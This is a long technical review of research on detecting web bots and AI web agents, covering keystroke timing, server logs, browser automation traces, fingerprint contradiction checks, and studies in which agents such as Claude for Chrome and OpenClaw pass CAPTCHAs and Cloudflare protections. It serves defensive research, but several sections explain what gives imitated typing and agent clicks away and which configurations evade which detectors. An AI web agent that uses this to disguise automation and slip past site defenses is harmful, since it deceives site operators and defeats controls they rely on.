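Pointer movements fill only a small part of most visits. Visitors spend the rest typing, reading or doing nothing, and detectors time these too. Two of the measurements are called "dwell time". Key dwell time, or hold time, is how long a typist holds a key down, usually about a tenth of a second. Page dwell time is how long a visitor stays on a page, which may be seconds or hours. Only a script in the page can record hold times, but the server can estimate page dwell times from its logs.

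### Hold times, gaps and overlaps

The event stream contains two timestamps for each key, one for the press and one for the release. Suppose someone types "the":

| Key | Pressed | Released | Hold time | Gap before the next key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 ms | 110 ms | 110 ms | −20 ms |
| h | 90 ms | 180 ms | 90 ms | 60 ms |
| e | 240 ms | 330 ms | 90 ms | none |

The gap runs from the release of one key to the press of the next. The first gap here is negative because the typist pressed "h" 20 milliseconds before letting go of "t". Such overlaps are common in human typing, but a script that presses and releases one key at a time never produces them.

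Many detectors also use the time from one press to the next, which is the hold time plus the gap (110 − 20 = 90 ms for the first pair). Hold times and gaps therefore contain all the timing information. A bot that imitates typing has to get only those two quantities right, but the difficulty is in getting them right together.

### Why matching the averages is not enough

A bot could draw each gap between keystrokes at random from the recorded gaps of thousands of people. Over many visits, its gaps would have the same average and spread as theirs, but each sentence would mix the rhythms of fast and slow typists.

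Suppose people's average gaps between keystrokes differ with a standard deviation of 60 ms, and each person's gaps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 80 ms. Gaps pooled from many people then have a standard deviation of √(60² + 80²) = 100 ms. A bot that draws each gap independently from this pool types more irregularly within a sentence than a person does (100 ms instead of 80). Its sentences are also too similar to each other: with 30 gaps per sentence, their average gaps have a standard deviation of only 100/√30 ≈ 18 ms, compared with √(60² + 80²/30) ≈ 62 ms for sentences typed by different people.

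Typing times also depend on the text, because a letter takes longer to type after some letters than after others. A person who notices a wrong letter hesitates, deletes it and types on. A bot that never makes mistakes lacks this pattern, and one that inserts them at random also has to imitate the hesitation and correction.

### Detectors tested on synthetic typing

In *BeCAPTCHA-Type* (2023), DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues trained detectors on recordings of people who each typed 15 sentences. The full collection holds 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 people. They generated synthetic typing in three ways. A "universal" generator drew times from everyone's pooled data, a "user-dependent" one drew them from a single person's data, and a neural network learned a separate range of times for each key. DeAlcala and colleagues had published the first two generators in 2022.

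The detectors judged the first 30 keystrokes of a sentence. When trained on sentences from 500 people and an equal number of synthetic ones, the three best were 99% to 100% accurate on universal and neural-network typing, and 90% to 99% accurate on user-dependent typing. The lower accuracy on user-dependent typing fits the calculation above, since a generator that copies one person doesn't mix fast and slow typists.

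A fourth detector, which treated each measurement as independent, never exceeded 70% accuracy, so much of the evidence was apparently in how the times related to one another. A fifth, trained only on human typing, was right about half the time, no better than chance. The mouse-movement detector that Acien's group trained only on human data did almost as badly.

Detectors differed most on typing from a generator they had not trained on. A random forest trained on the universal generator's typing was 84% accurate on the neural network's typing when the training data came from 20 people, 68% with 100 and 51% with 500. Accuracy probably fell because the forest learned the universal generator's peculiarities more thoroughly with more data. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes keystrokes in order and retains information about earlier ones, improved from 48% with 20 people to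 99% with 500. But both generators drew each timing independently of the previous ones, so the LSTM may have learned a flaw they shared.

*Emerging Threats to Online Security* (See, 2025), a doctoral thesis, includes a 2024 study that tested typing without that flaw. See and three colleagues used a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, to produce whole sequences of up to 30 keystrokes. Judging by its reported scores, a support vector machine trained on universal typing caught about 1% of these sequences and wrongly flagged about 2% of people, so the imitation passed slightly more often than real typing did. Training the same kind of detector on diffusion typing raised its accuracy on such typing to 73%, but it then missed nearly every sequence with purely random timing.

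An LSTM trained on a mixture of all the generators was about 98% accurate on each of them. Leaving out which keys people pressed lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points. This is useful for privacy, because a detector that records keys on a login page also records passwords. The study didn't test the LSTM on a generator outside the mixture. Real visitors make many typing errors, but See and the other authors removed these from the human data, and they warn that their detector may therefore mistake such errors for automation.

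*QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) examined USB devices that pose as keyboards and type malicious commands. The detectors used only how long each key was held and the gaps between keystrokes. Here too, training on generators that worked in different ways helped more than using a more complex detector. More sophisticated generators didn't consistently evade detection better. The study used offline simulations, without physical devices.

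A detector trained only on crude bots can score perfectly against them and still miss nearly all bots that imitate human timing. In *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, Condrey (2026) trained five classifiers on 13,000 human writing sessions and on crude automated typing. All five reached an AUC of 1.000, but they accepted at least 99.8% of sessions with imitated human timing. Condrey also tried a stricter threshold on a single feature, the irregularity of the intervals between keys. A threshold that wrongly rejected 16% of people still let through 59% of the most convincing imitations, and one that rejected 33% of people let through 44%.

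These results are compatible with the 98% from See's thesis, because Condrey's classifiers had never trained on imitated typing and used seven summary statistics per session instead of the sequence of keystrokes. A detector trained on good imitations can probably catch similar ones, but no published test shows how it would do against an attacker who keeps adjusting the typing. Many visits also contain too little typing to judge. A search term may be ten letters long, and a password manager fills in a login form without any keystrokes.

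### What server logs show

On nearly every visit, the server logs what the visitor requested and when, even if the visitor never types. If someone opens pages at 0, 40, 45 and 130 seconds, the dwell times for the first three pages are 40, 5 and 85 seconds. The log gives no dwell time for the last page, because no request follows it. It also can't show whether the visitor spent those 85 seconds reading or away from the screen.

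For the detector in *Detection of Advanced Web Bots*, Iliou and colleagues collected 19 log features from earlier research. The features include the number of requests, the share that fetch images, the share that end in errors, the length of the session, the browsing speed and the standard deviation of the times between requests. Several of these mainly catch bots that don't use a browser, such as scrapers that request no images. When a bot uses a real browser, the useful evidence is mostly the pace of the visit and the order of the pages.

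Evenly spaced requests are the easiest sign to spot. If a program requests a page every ten seconds, the intervals between its requests have a standard deviation of zero. Another study in See's thesis uses regular timing as one of its rules for labeling obvious bots. That study also trained a classifier on the routes visitors took through a real online shop, and the classifier achieved precision and recall above 98%. But the labels came partly from rules like the one on timing. If a slow, irregular bot had evaded those rules, the researchers may have labeled it as a person and scored the classifier as correct for accepting it.

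Random delays remove the even spacing between a bot's page requests, and people's pace varies so much that a detector can't set strict limits on it. One shopper opens five products in five seconds to compare them, and another spends ten minutes on one. The log also contains little data about each visit. A visitor who opens 15 pages leaves only 14 intervals, while a few seconds of mouse movement can produce a hundred events.

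### Logs and mouse movements together

Iliou and colleagues tested whether mouse movements could make up for this weakness. They left out simple scripts, which are easy to catch by other means, and used the moderate and advanced bots from their taxonomy. The moderate bots did not imitate people and chose links at random. The advanced bots tended to stay on one topic, moved the pointer along lines of text as if reading, and paused according to the length of the text.

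One classifier scored the logs and another scored the mouse movements. The researchers then compared several ways to combine the scores. In the method they called fusion, the detector used only the mouse score when it was clearly high or low, and averaged the two scores otherwise.

| Evidence | Accuracy, moderate bots | Accuracy, advanced bots |
|---|---|---|
| Logs alone | 90% | 87% |
| Mouse movements alone | 100% | 93% |
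| Flag if either classifier flags | 97% | 90% |
| Average of the two scores | 100% | 97% |
| Fusion | 100% | 100% |

A rule that flagged a visit if either classifier did was worse than the mouse classifier alone, because it produced the false alarms of both. In the test with advanced bots, the log classifier wrongly flagged one human session and the mouse classifier flagged two others, so the combined rule flagged all three. Averaging the two classifiers' outputs cleared all three sessions but missed one bot.

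These percentages come from only 30 test sessions, 15 human and 15 automated, so each error changes the accuracy by more than three points. Fusion beat averaging by a single session. Even 30 correct answers out of 30 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 90%. The researchers also produced all the human sessions themselves.

They therefore ran a second experiment with 28 other people, none of whom appeared in both the training and test data. Detection improved considerably with both logs and mouse movements. Iliou and colleagues attribute this to the new visitors' more varied behavior, which made the bots' similarity to each other stand out. The length of the visits may have helped too. The people averaged about 22 requests per session. The advanced bots averaged about 13 because they still followed the range set in the first experiment, which an operator could easily change.

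In the first experiment, the detector was already very accurate on advanced bots after two requests, and its accuracy didn't rise steadily with more requests. This is some evidence against Cloudflare's argument that bots are harder to recognize from a brief look than from a whole session, although these bots were much cruder than the ones Cloudflare has in mind.

### How quickly several signals reach a verdict

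Stopping a bot before it finishes its task requires a fast decision as well as an accurate one. *In-Application Defense Against Evasive Web Scans through Behavioral Analysis* (Ousat, Shariatnasab and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebGuard, a system that records more than 40 kinds of browser event, including clicks, scrolling, key presses and changes of focus. An LSTM updates its classification after each event and stops when the result has been the same a set number of times in a row.

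With all these signals, WebGuard was 96% accurate in less than a second. With mouse movements alone, it needed at least ten seconds to reach 95%. The researchers explain the difference with a result from statistics. If $D$ is the average evidence that one event provides for telling a bot from a person, and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of missing a bot, the number of events needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{D}$$

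For $D = 0.2$ and a 1% chance of a miss, this gives about 23 events. A detector that can use only a tenth of the events, each equally informative, has to wait ten times as long to collect 23. The formula treats events as independent, which they aren't, but it does show the method's limit, which is that the necessary wait grows without bound as an imitation improves and $D$ falls towards zero.

The experiment probably made detection too easy. The human data came from 46 sessions, averaging about 35 minutes, in which people answered a 40-question course survey. The bots included a vulnerability scanner, a tool that clicks and types at random to test websites, and programs that moved the mouse to random positions for ten seconds. Most of the bots weren't trying to do what the people were doing, so the classifier could partly rely on differences between the tasks rather than between people and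 bots. Ousat and colleagues also split the data by event, so one person's session could supply both training and test data.

One set of bots added artificial pauses between movements. When the researchers sorted sessions by similarity without using labels, these bots still mostly formed a group of their own, so pauses alone didn't make them resemble people.

### What slow pacing costs the operator

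Even if slow pacing works as a disguise, it reduces how much each bot can do. An operator who needs $R$ pages an hour and spends $\tau$ seconds on each has to run

$$S = \frac{R\,\tau}{3600}$$

sessions at the same time. To collect 20,000 product pages an hour at one page per second, six sessions are enough. At 30 seconds per page, the operator needs 167. If each session also ends after 20 pages, because few people read hundreds in a row, the operator has to start 1,000 visits an hour and make them look like different visitors. The waiting itself takes little computing power, but every open browser uses memory, and the visits need enough network addresses to avoid an obvious link between them.

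A detector that forces bots to slow down can therefore give a site some protection even when it fails to identify them. Like the comparison with stored recordings, slowing bots down helps most against large operations, such as scraping or testing stolen passwords, and little against a break-in to a single account. It also hinders bots that have to buy limited stock before people do. The delay matters little to a person whose web agent books one flight, since the agent already pauses while its language model chooses the next action, though the pattern of those pauses may let a detector identify it.

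## Traces that automation leaves in the event stream

A web agent's pauses come from its language model, but its clicks, keystrokes and scrolls come from the software that carries out the model's decisions in the browser. That software affects which events the page receives and how far apart they arrive. A bot can therefore move the cursor along a convincingly human path and still produce events or timing that no mouse would.

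### How a movement reaches the page

A mouse reports each small movement to the computer, often hundreds of times a second. The browser bundles these reports and passes them to the page as movement events, typically up to about 60 a second. Half a second of movement towards an on-screen button produces around 30 events. The press and release of the mouse button follow, roughly a tenth of a second apart. If the person turns the wheel, the page receives wheel events as well as scroll events as its position changes.

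Automation software bypasses the input hardware. Frameworks such as Playwright send commands to the browser, usually through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a control channel meant for web developers. A single command can click a button, and the browser then creates the click's events. There may be no mouse-movement events before the click, or just one at the button, and the release may come a millisecond or two after the press. A scroll command can move the page without any wheel events.

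Browsers mark events as untrusted if a script in the page made them. This doesn't help much in detecting bots, because clicks from automation frameworks generally count as trusted.

A bot may also fail to produce the human timing it was programmed to imitate. Wang and colleagues compared the code of Browser Use, an open-source web agent, with the keystrokes their honey site received from it. The gaps between keystrokes were shorter, and the hold times longer, than the code specified. They suspect that the browser, busy redrawing the text, queued the events and released them in bursts.

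### Detectors with no class for agents

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues tested how much these traces reveal. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright. The ten tasks included filling in a form, logging in, reading several linked pages and dragging objects.

The human data came from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHA puzzles with a mouse. The researchers simulated the conventional bots instead of recording real programs visiting a page. They drew 5,000 sets of feature values from bell curves, with separate curves for crude, moderately capable and human-like bots.

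They first trained four detectors to separate people from the simulated bots, then gave them the agent sessions.

| Two-class detector | Agents accepted as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a transformer network for tabular data | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 0% |

Next they added a third class for agents and retrained. Three types of model, each trained on ten different random divisions of the data, identified every agent in the test sets and never labeled a person or a bot as an agent.

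Differences in training data explain the earlier failures more simply than the lack of a separate agent class, which Choudhary and colleagues blame. The three-class detectors had trained on hundreds of agents, and the two-class detectors on none. The researchers concede in a footnote that a two-class detector would also catch agents if it had trained on them under the label "bot". A separate class is still useful to a site that wants to treat agents and other bots differently, for example by admitting shopping agents and blocking scrapers.

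Using only two classes, the boosted trees caught every agent, which also fits poorly with the researchers' argument. They call this result coincidental because the model relied on missing scroll events and missing movement before clicks, but they later give much the same absences as the reason the three-class detectors work.

### Human paths with automated clicks

The researchers then had the agent imitate people at four levels of sophistication, and compared the results with its unmodified behavior.

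| Imitation | Sessions | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,025 | 100% |
| Curved paths, with random delays | 150 | 100% |
| Paths from a learned generator | 300 | 100% |
| Generated paths, with added tremor and human timing | 300 | 100% |
| Replayed human paths | 524 | 100% |

The replays used recorded movements, stretched and rotated so that each ended in the right place. The recordings came from a fifth of the human data, which had been kept out of training. The agent was also made to plan its actions in advance, which removed its usual pauses between them.

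None of this helped, because the software still clicked by programmatic command, with no movement events leading up to the click, even after a replayed movement. It also still scrolled without producing wheel events.

This explanation also points to a weakness in the test. The stronger imitations were supposed to include human-like click durations, yet the researchers report that nearly constant click durations helped identify the agents. Perhaps the imitated durations never reached the page. If so, the experiment tested how well a human path disguises an automated click, but not what happens when a bot imitates both the path and the click duration.

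The number of sessions matters less, but the paper overstates it. It reports 22,990 predictions without a miss and calculates from them a true detection rate of at least 99.984%. But the predictions came from only 2,299 sessions, each scored ten times, and each time about 70% of the unmodified sessions were in the training data. The 1,274 imitation sessions are a fairer test. The detector missed none of them, which by the same statistical method is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 0.3%. For the 524 replays, also with no misses, the upper limit is 0.7%.

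### Two useful features and one useless one

To find out how little a detector needs, Choudhary and colleagues took 17 numerical features and trained a classifier on every combination of up to five, 9,401 in all. They judged the results partly by the F1 score, which combines the detection rate $R$ with the precision $P$, the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for people, bots and agents.

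Two features were enough to catch every agent at every level of imitation. One such pair was the number of movement events per second and the variation in how long the mouse button stayed down. With this pair, the classifier produced no false alarms for agents but still confused some people with simulated bots, so its macro-F1 was 0.904. The best set of five features reached 0.991. The paper is inconsistent about whether the classifier also kept seven yes-or-no features, such as whether the session contained any mouse events, throughout the search. If it did, the classifier with this pair used nine features in total.

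A classifier trained only on the straightness of the pointer's path also detected every agent, but only because it labeled every visit an agent. With equal numbers of people, bots and agents, its precision for agents was 1/3 and its F1 was 0.5. The other two classes had an F1 of 0, so the macro-F1 was 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Its AUC was 0.5, the same as guessing.

One of the researchers' own search methods chose this detector. It added features one at a time to maximize

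$$\text{detection rate} + 0.01 \times \text{macro-F1}$$

Flagging everyone scores 1 + 0.0017 = 1.0017. A detector that caught 99% of agents could score no more than 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, even if it made almost no other mistakes. The search therefore selected the useless detector that flags everyone, and stopped. Choudhary and colleagues noticed the problem because they also checked precision, and they warn against using this feature alone.

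The researchers had also designed four features to capture how an agent pauses to think and then acts in a burst, but all four turned out to be unnecessary. They conclude that their detector recognizes the automation software rather than the reasoning of the language model behind it.

### Why the 100% applies to one route

The people in the study solved puzzles with a mouse, while the agents also typed and scrolled, so a classifier could have learned to tell the tasks apart instead of the visitors. It could also have used the way missing data was coded, because the scrolling feature was zero for people, who had nothing to scroll, and blank for agents.

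Choudhary and colleagues tested for this by removing the features for typing, scrolling and gaps between actions, then the yes-or-no features. With only nine mouse and timing features left, the detectors still caught every agent at every level. Macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.991 to 0.978 for SAINT and from 0.996 to 0.985 for the boosted trees.

This is a reasonable control, but it still includes the number of movement events per second, which also depends on the task. According to the *CapyCap Mouse Movement Dataset* page, the human data came from puzzle games such as herding sheep and stacking shapes. These require frequent mouse movement, while someone reading an article may hardly move the mouse. The games also logged the pointer's position at a fixed rate of 240 times a second, whereas the agent recordings consisted of browser events. Some of the difference between people and agents may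 therefore come from the recording method, which the control can't rule out.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, avoided the first problem by giving people and agents the same tasks. They ran six web agents 30 times each and recruited 30 people. In cross-validation, they repeatedly trained a classifier on most of the sessions and tested it on the rest. Using behavior alone, it correctly identified every person and agent. But the features included which pages a visitor had opened, and four of the agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, so the classifier could recognize some agents by the missing page.

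The agents' events also differed with how each one controlled the browser. Skyvern and AutoGen filled in text with almost no keystrokes. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI worked from screenshots, moved the pointer between click points and typed letter by letter, with around 40 to 70 key presses per session. A detector that relies on missing keystrokes would catch Skyvern and AutoGen but could easily miss the other three.

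Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, found a similar dependence when they tried to identify which of 14 language models was controlling a browser. When all the models used the same automation package, a classifier identified some of them with an F1 of up to 0.96, mostly from their timing. A classifier trained on one package and tested on another did little better than chance. Training on both packages raised the macro-F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81.

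The Munich result therefore applies to Claude controlling a browser through Playwright, with imitation applied mainly to its paths and pauses. If a share $w_r$ of the agents visiting a site uses route $r$, and the detector catches a share $d_r$ of those, its overall detection rate is

$$d = \sum_r w_r\,d_r$$

Suppose 70% of agents use a route on which the detector catches every agent. If nobody has tested the other routes, the detector's overall detection rate could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. An operator who wants to evade the detector can also choose the route with the lowest detection rate, $d_r$.

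Choudhary and colleagues expect other frameworks that use the same control channel to leave similar traces, but they know of no measurements that confirm this. They excluded input that enters through the operating system, as input from a real mouse does, and they think it would probably evade their detector. One of their examples of such input is Anthropic's Computer Use, so tools that aren't meant to hide a bot can also send input this way.

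### Seven agents on one honey site

Wang and colleagues' *FP-Agent* experiment covers a wider range of software. The seven agents were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and the 56 students did each of the three tasks several times on their own computers. The classifier assigned each visit to one of eight classes, one for each agent and one for people.

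| Features | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 418 browser features | 0.82 |
| 50 behavioral features | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 |

The browser features did worse mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome looked identical when they ran on the same Mac. Their behavior set them apart, especially the way they entered text.

| Visitor | How text entered a field | Average gap between keys | Average hold time |
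|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet | Pasted | none | not comparable |
| Claude for Chrome | Filled in by the program, or typed if told to | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
| Browser Use | Typed | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Skyvern | Typed, except for most of any long text | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Students | Typed | 120 ms | 97 ms |

Each click by an agent came with a single pointer movement event at the target, while the students produced a steady stream of movement events between clicks. The agents also scrolled in jumps, either straight to the required element or in a series of short steps.

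Such traces can change easily. When the forum task told the agents to type their replies instead of pasting them, Claude for Chrome switched from filling in fields to pressing keys. A detector that checked only for missing keystrokes would have failed after this change to one sentence of the instructions, although the agent still typed far too fast for a person.

### What the near-perfect score leaves open

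Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on a random 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. This fairly tests whether these seven agents and these students behave differently on these tasks, and they clearly do. It can't show how the classifier would treat new people, devices or agents. The students contributed about ten records each, so the chance that all of a given student's records ended up in the test set was roughly $0.2^{10}$, or one in ten million. Nearly every student in the test set had therefore also supplied training data. The agents' test visits likewise repeated their training visits on the same machines.

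The test set also contained only about 109 human records. Even if the classifier got all of them right, its true false-positive rate could be almost 3%. On a site where 1% of visits come from agents, that rate would make about three out of four flags wrong.

To test the classifiers on an unfamiliar task, the researchers trained them on two tasks and tested them on the third. The F1 score of the behavioral classifier dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80. In some of its errors, it may have mistaken one agent for another, which matters less if a site only needs to recognize people. With browser features added, the score stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. Wang and colleagues conclude that browser features help on new tasks, but the same laptops appeared in training and testing here as well, so the classifier may have recognized the devices. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports a harder test,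 in which released agent detectors classified the behavior of a purpose-built evasive agent as human.

The behavioral classifier needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best score, but most agents finished their tasks within three minutes. With browser features added, the classifier needed about one minute.

### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also turned on the two controls for AI bots in Cloudflare's free plan and had the agents repeat the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, while *FP-Agent* could detect all seven agents. Cloudflare probably recognized Manus because the agent identified itself, since Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but their agents completed the tasks anyway.

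*FP-Agent had* trained on about 800 visits from each of the seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's Block AI Bots setting, as Fayolle and colleagues describe it, relies on lists of known identity strings and network addresses. An agent that runs in an ordinary browser on a home connection may match neither list. The comparison shows that these free controls miss most such agents, but it didn't test the trained model behind Cloudflare's bot scores.

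The failure also occurred on other sites. Between January and May 2026, Fayolle and colleagues sent six web agents to sites protected by CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles, Cloudflare's free tools and combinations of defenses, and some of the agents got past all of them.

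## Browser fingerprints and checks for contradictions

A detector that relies on behavior has to wait until the visitor does something. Wang and colleagues' behavioral classifier, for instance, needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best score. Browser properties are available as soon as the page loads, so a site can check them before the visitor touches the mouse. Bot operators can change what a browser reports, but the false values often contradict the true ones that remain.

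### What a browser reveals

With each request, a browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that gives the browser's name, version and operating system. A script in the page can read many more properties, such as screen size, time zone, languages, fonts, memory, number of processor cores and touch support. FingerprintJS, a widely used open-source library, collects more than 30 of them.

Companies that track people with browser fingerprints want every person's fingerprint to be different. A bot detector instead needs values that are common among bots and rare among people. To find such values, Fayolle and colleagues score how strongly a value $v$ of a property $A$ points to a particular tool $t$:

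$$V(A,v,t) = P(A=v \mid t)\,\bigl(1 - P(A=v \mid \text{other tools})\bigr)$$

If 90% of an agent's visits and 5% of other visits report 32 processor cores, that value scores 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86 for the agent. Agents that run on a company's servers were easy to recognize this way because the servers tend to be identical. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen size that no other tool in the study had, so that size scored 1. In a small study, though, a value that appears in only one tool can still be common on the web.

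A classifier trained on labeled visits learns which values matter and can also learn which combinations matter. For example, Safari and Windows are each common, but a visit that reports both is suspicious because Apple stopped making Safari for Windows years ago.

Some properties exist only in automated browsers, and a single one can reveal a bot. For *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular websites and recorded which properties the sites' scripts read. On 46% of the 7,944 sites with usable data, scripts checked for at least one property whose only use is to reveal automation.

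Sites that check for bots don't always block them. About 7% of sites blocked the ordinary version of the Chromium browser under automated control, and 15% blocked the "headless" version, which runs without a visible window and identifies itself in its request headers. The researchers then revisited sites that had blocked only the headless version, using headless Chromium with headers that matched the ordinary version's. Of the 784 sites that responded, 590 let it in, apparently because they had relied on the bot to identify itself.

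### Why one change leads to a contradiction

An operator may want a bot on a rented server to look like a phone, or 1,000 visits from one computer to look like 1,000 visitors. In both cases the bot has to report false properties. Many properties of a real device depend on one another. A phone's model determines its screen size, for example, and the user's location usually determines the time zone.

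Suppose a detector compares 20 properties in pairs, so that each property appears in 19 of the 190 pairs. In many pairs, the two properties don't constrain each other. For example, any language can go with any amount of memory. But if a bot changes one property that constrains ten others, and each of the ten has an independent 80% chance of still fitting, the chance that all ten fit is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

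A contradiction within a visit is a pair of properties that can't both be true, such as a visitor identifying itself as an iPhone but reporting no touchscreen. The properties may also come from different channels. For example, Wang and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac while it pasted text with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

A contradiction across visits is a change in a property that should stay the same. To detect one, a site must recognize the returning browser, usually by a cookie, a small piece of data that the site stores in the browser and receives back on later visits. If a browser returns with the same cookie but six processor cores instead of four, at least one of those numbers is probably false. Commercial services keep records that allow this comparison. *Understanding Server-side Commercial Fingerprinting* (Luo, Ritter and colleagues,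 2026) tested the largest service and found that it combines browser properties with stored information about cookies and IP addresses. This makes it considerably more robust than a system that uses only what the browser reports.

Sites can train a model instead of writing every check by hand. In *Browser Polygraph*, Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues (2024) trained one to predict whether a visitor's properties fit the browser named in its user-agent string. *Picasso* describes a more active test, in which the server sends the visitor a challenge that reveals its real device type.

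### Half a million visits from paid bots

In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how well commercial detectors catch bots that alter their fingerprints. They bought visits from 20 services that advertised "realistic and undetectable traffic". Some website owners buy such traffic to inflate the number of times their advertisements appear. The bots only have to load a page, so detectors have little behavior to judge.

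The researchers gave each service its own secret web address on a honey site, a method that Wang and colleagues later adopted. The site received 507,080 requests between September and November 2023. Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD (from the makers of FingerprintJS), classified each request.

DataDome missed 44.56% of the requests and BotD missed 52.93%. The companies advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%. Those figures may still be right for ordinary traffic, because the researchers bought bots whose sellers promised they would evade detection.

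The averages also hide large differences between services. DataDome missed 3% of one service's requests and 97% of another's, and BotD's miss rate ranged from almost zero to 100%. Three services got every request past BotD, but DataDome caught 79% to 90% of those requests. Two others got more than 80% of their requests past both detectors. One service supplied 24% of all requests, so the averages depend partly on how much traffic the researchers bought from each service.

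Venugopalan and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict each detector's decisions from the browser properties alone. On requests outside the training data, the classifiers matched BotD's decisions 98% and DataDome's 82% of the time. BotD therefore seems to have relied almost entirely on these properties. DataDome, whose script also recorded mouse events, probably used other evidence as well. An attacker who can see a detector's decisions could train a substitute classifier in the same way.

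### Finding contradictions by counting

Many of the bots identified themselves as iPhones. Their requests reported 83 different screen resolutions, but real iPhones have only 12, so at least 71 of the reported resolutions were false. Browser time zones also conflicted with IP addresses. One service sold European traffic, and 99.8% of its requests came from IP addresses in European time zones, but only 56% of its browsers reported a European time zone.

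*FP-Inconsistent* turns this observation into a method for writing rules. For each value $a$ of one property, it counts the different values of another property that appear with it:

$$n(a) = \text{number of distinct values of } B \text{ among requests with } A = a$$

A person then goes through the values with the highest counts, decides which combinations can't exist and turns each of those into a rule. A high count doesn't prove that a combination is impossible, since Windows computers, for example, come with a huge variety of screens. The method works best for devices that exist in only a few versions.

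To limit the work, the researchers sorted 20 properties into overlapping groups for the screen, the device, the browser and the location, and compared only properties in the same group. This left 58 pairs instead of 190, but this method would miss a contradiction between, say, the location and the screen.

The checks across visits flag a request if a property that can't change, such as the number of processor cores, differs from every value already seen with the same cookie. They also flag a new time zone from the same IP address. These checks can't catch a bot's first request, because they have nothing to compare it with.

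| Checks added to the detector | Detection rate, DataDome | Detection rate, BotD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.44% | 47.07% |
| Across visits | 56.53% | 48.09% |
| Within a visit | 76.04% | 70.33% |
| Both | 76.88% | 70.86% |

Together, the checks reduced the traffic that evaded DataDome by 48.11% and the traffic that evaded BotD by 44.95%. About 23% of all requests still evaded DataDome, and about 29% still evaded BotD.

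Nearly all of the improvement came from checking for contradictions within a visit. The checks across visits added about one percentage point on their own and less in combination. Venugopalan and colleagues point out that a bot can escape the cookie check by deleting its cookies. A site could instead recognize a device by tiny physical differences in its hardware, which a bot can't delete, but this would also make people easier to track.

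When the researchers derived the rules from 80% of the requests and tested them on the rest, detection fell by less than half a percentage point. The same 20 services presumably supplied both portions, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would detect new bots.

### The cost in false alarms

To find out how often the rules flag real people, the researchers gave students at their university a separate address on the honey site. The rules passed 96.84% of the students' 2,206 requests and wrongly flagged about 70. The researchers suspect that some students were experimenting with tools that change the user-agent string. Because the researchers counted requests rather than people, a few students could have caused all the false alarms.

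If the rate holds elsewhere, it is too high for a site with few bots. A site that adds the rules to DataDome catches another 21.4% of bots and wrongly flags up to 3.2% of people's requests. With $p$ as the share of bots, the rules flag more additional bots than people only if

$$0.214\,p > 0.032\,(1-p)$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 13%. If bots make only 1% of 100,000 requests, the rules catch 214 more of them and flag about 3,100 requests from people.

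Venugopalan and colleagues suggest showing flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, and storing the result in a cookie so that people don't have to solve one every time. This makes false alarms less harmful, but it also gives bots another chance to get through, and many bots can now solve CAPTCHAs.

### Web agents against nine sets of defenses

The traffic in that study came from 2023, before web agents were common. Fayolle and colleagues sent 12 tools to their honey sites in January and February 2026. Three were simple download programs, three were browser automation frameworks, and six were web agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. Most of the agents had to fill in a short form and submit it with an identifier that changed with each page load, which proved that they had used the live page. Crawl4AI, which is designed mainly to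 collect content, only had to report the identifier.

The researchers ran the agents in 16 configurations, varying the language model, the location (their own laptops or the cloud), and any concealment modes (on or off).

| Defense | Agent configurations that got through, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| robots.txt, a file that asks bots to stay away | 16 |
| Filter that blocks known bots' user-agent strings | 16 |
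| Anubis, which makes the browser solve a computational puzzle | 16 |
| Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for CAPTCHAs | 14 |
| Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots | 13 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 10 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA | 4 |
| robots.txt, filter, Prosopo and Anubis together | 4 |
| robots.txt, filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's free tools together | 10 |

OpenClaw passed every defense with both language models tested, and Claude for Chrome did so with one of its two. Both agents used an ordinary Chrome browser on the researchers' laptops. Combining defenses added little protection. The four configurations that passed Prosopo on its own also passed the combination that included it. Eleven configurations passed Turnstile and Cloudflare's free tools separately, and ten of them passed the two combined.

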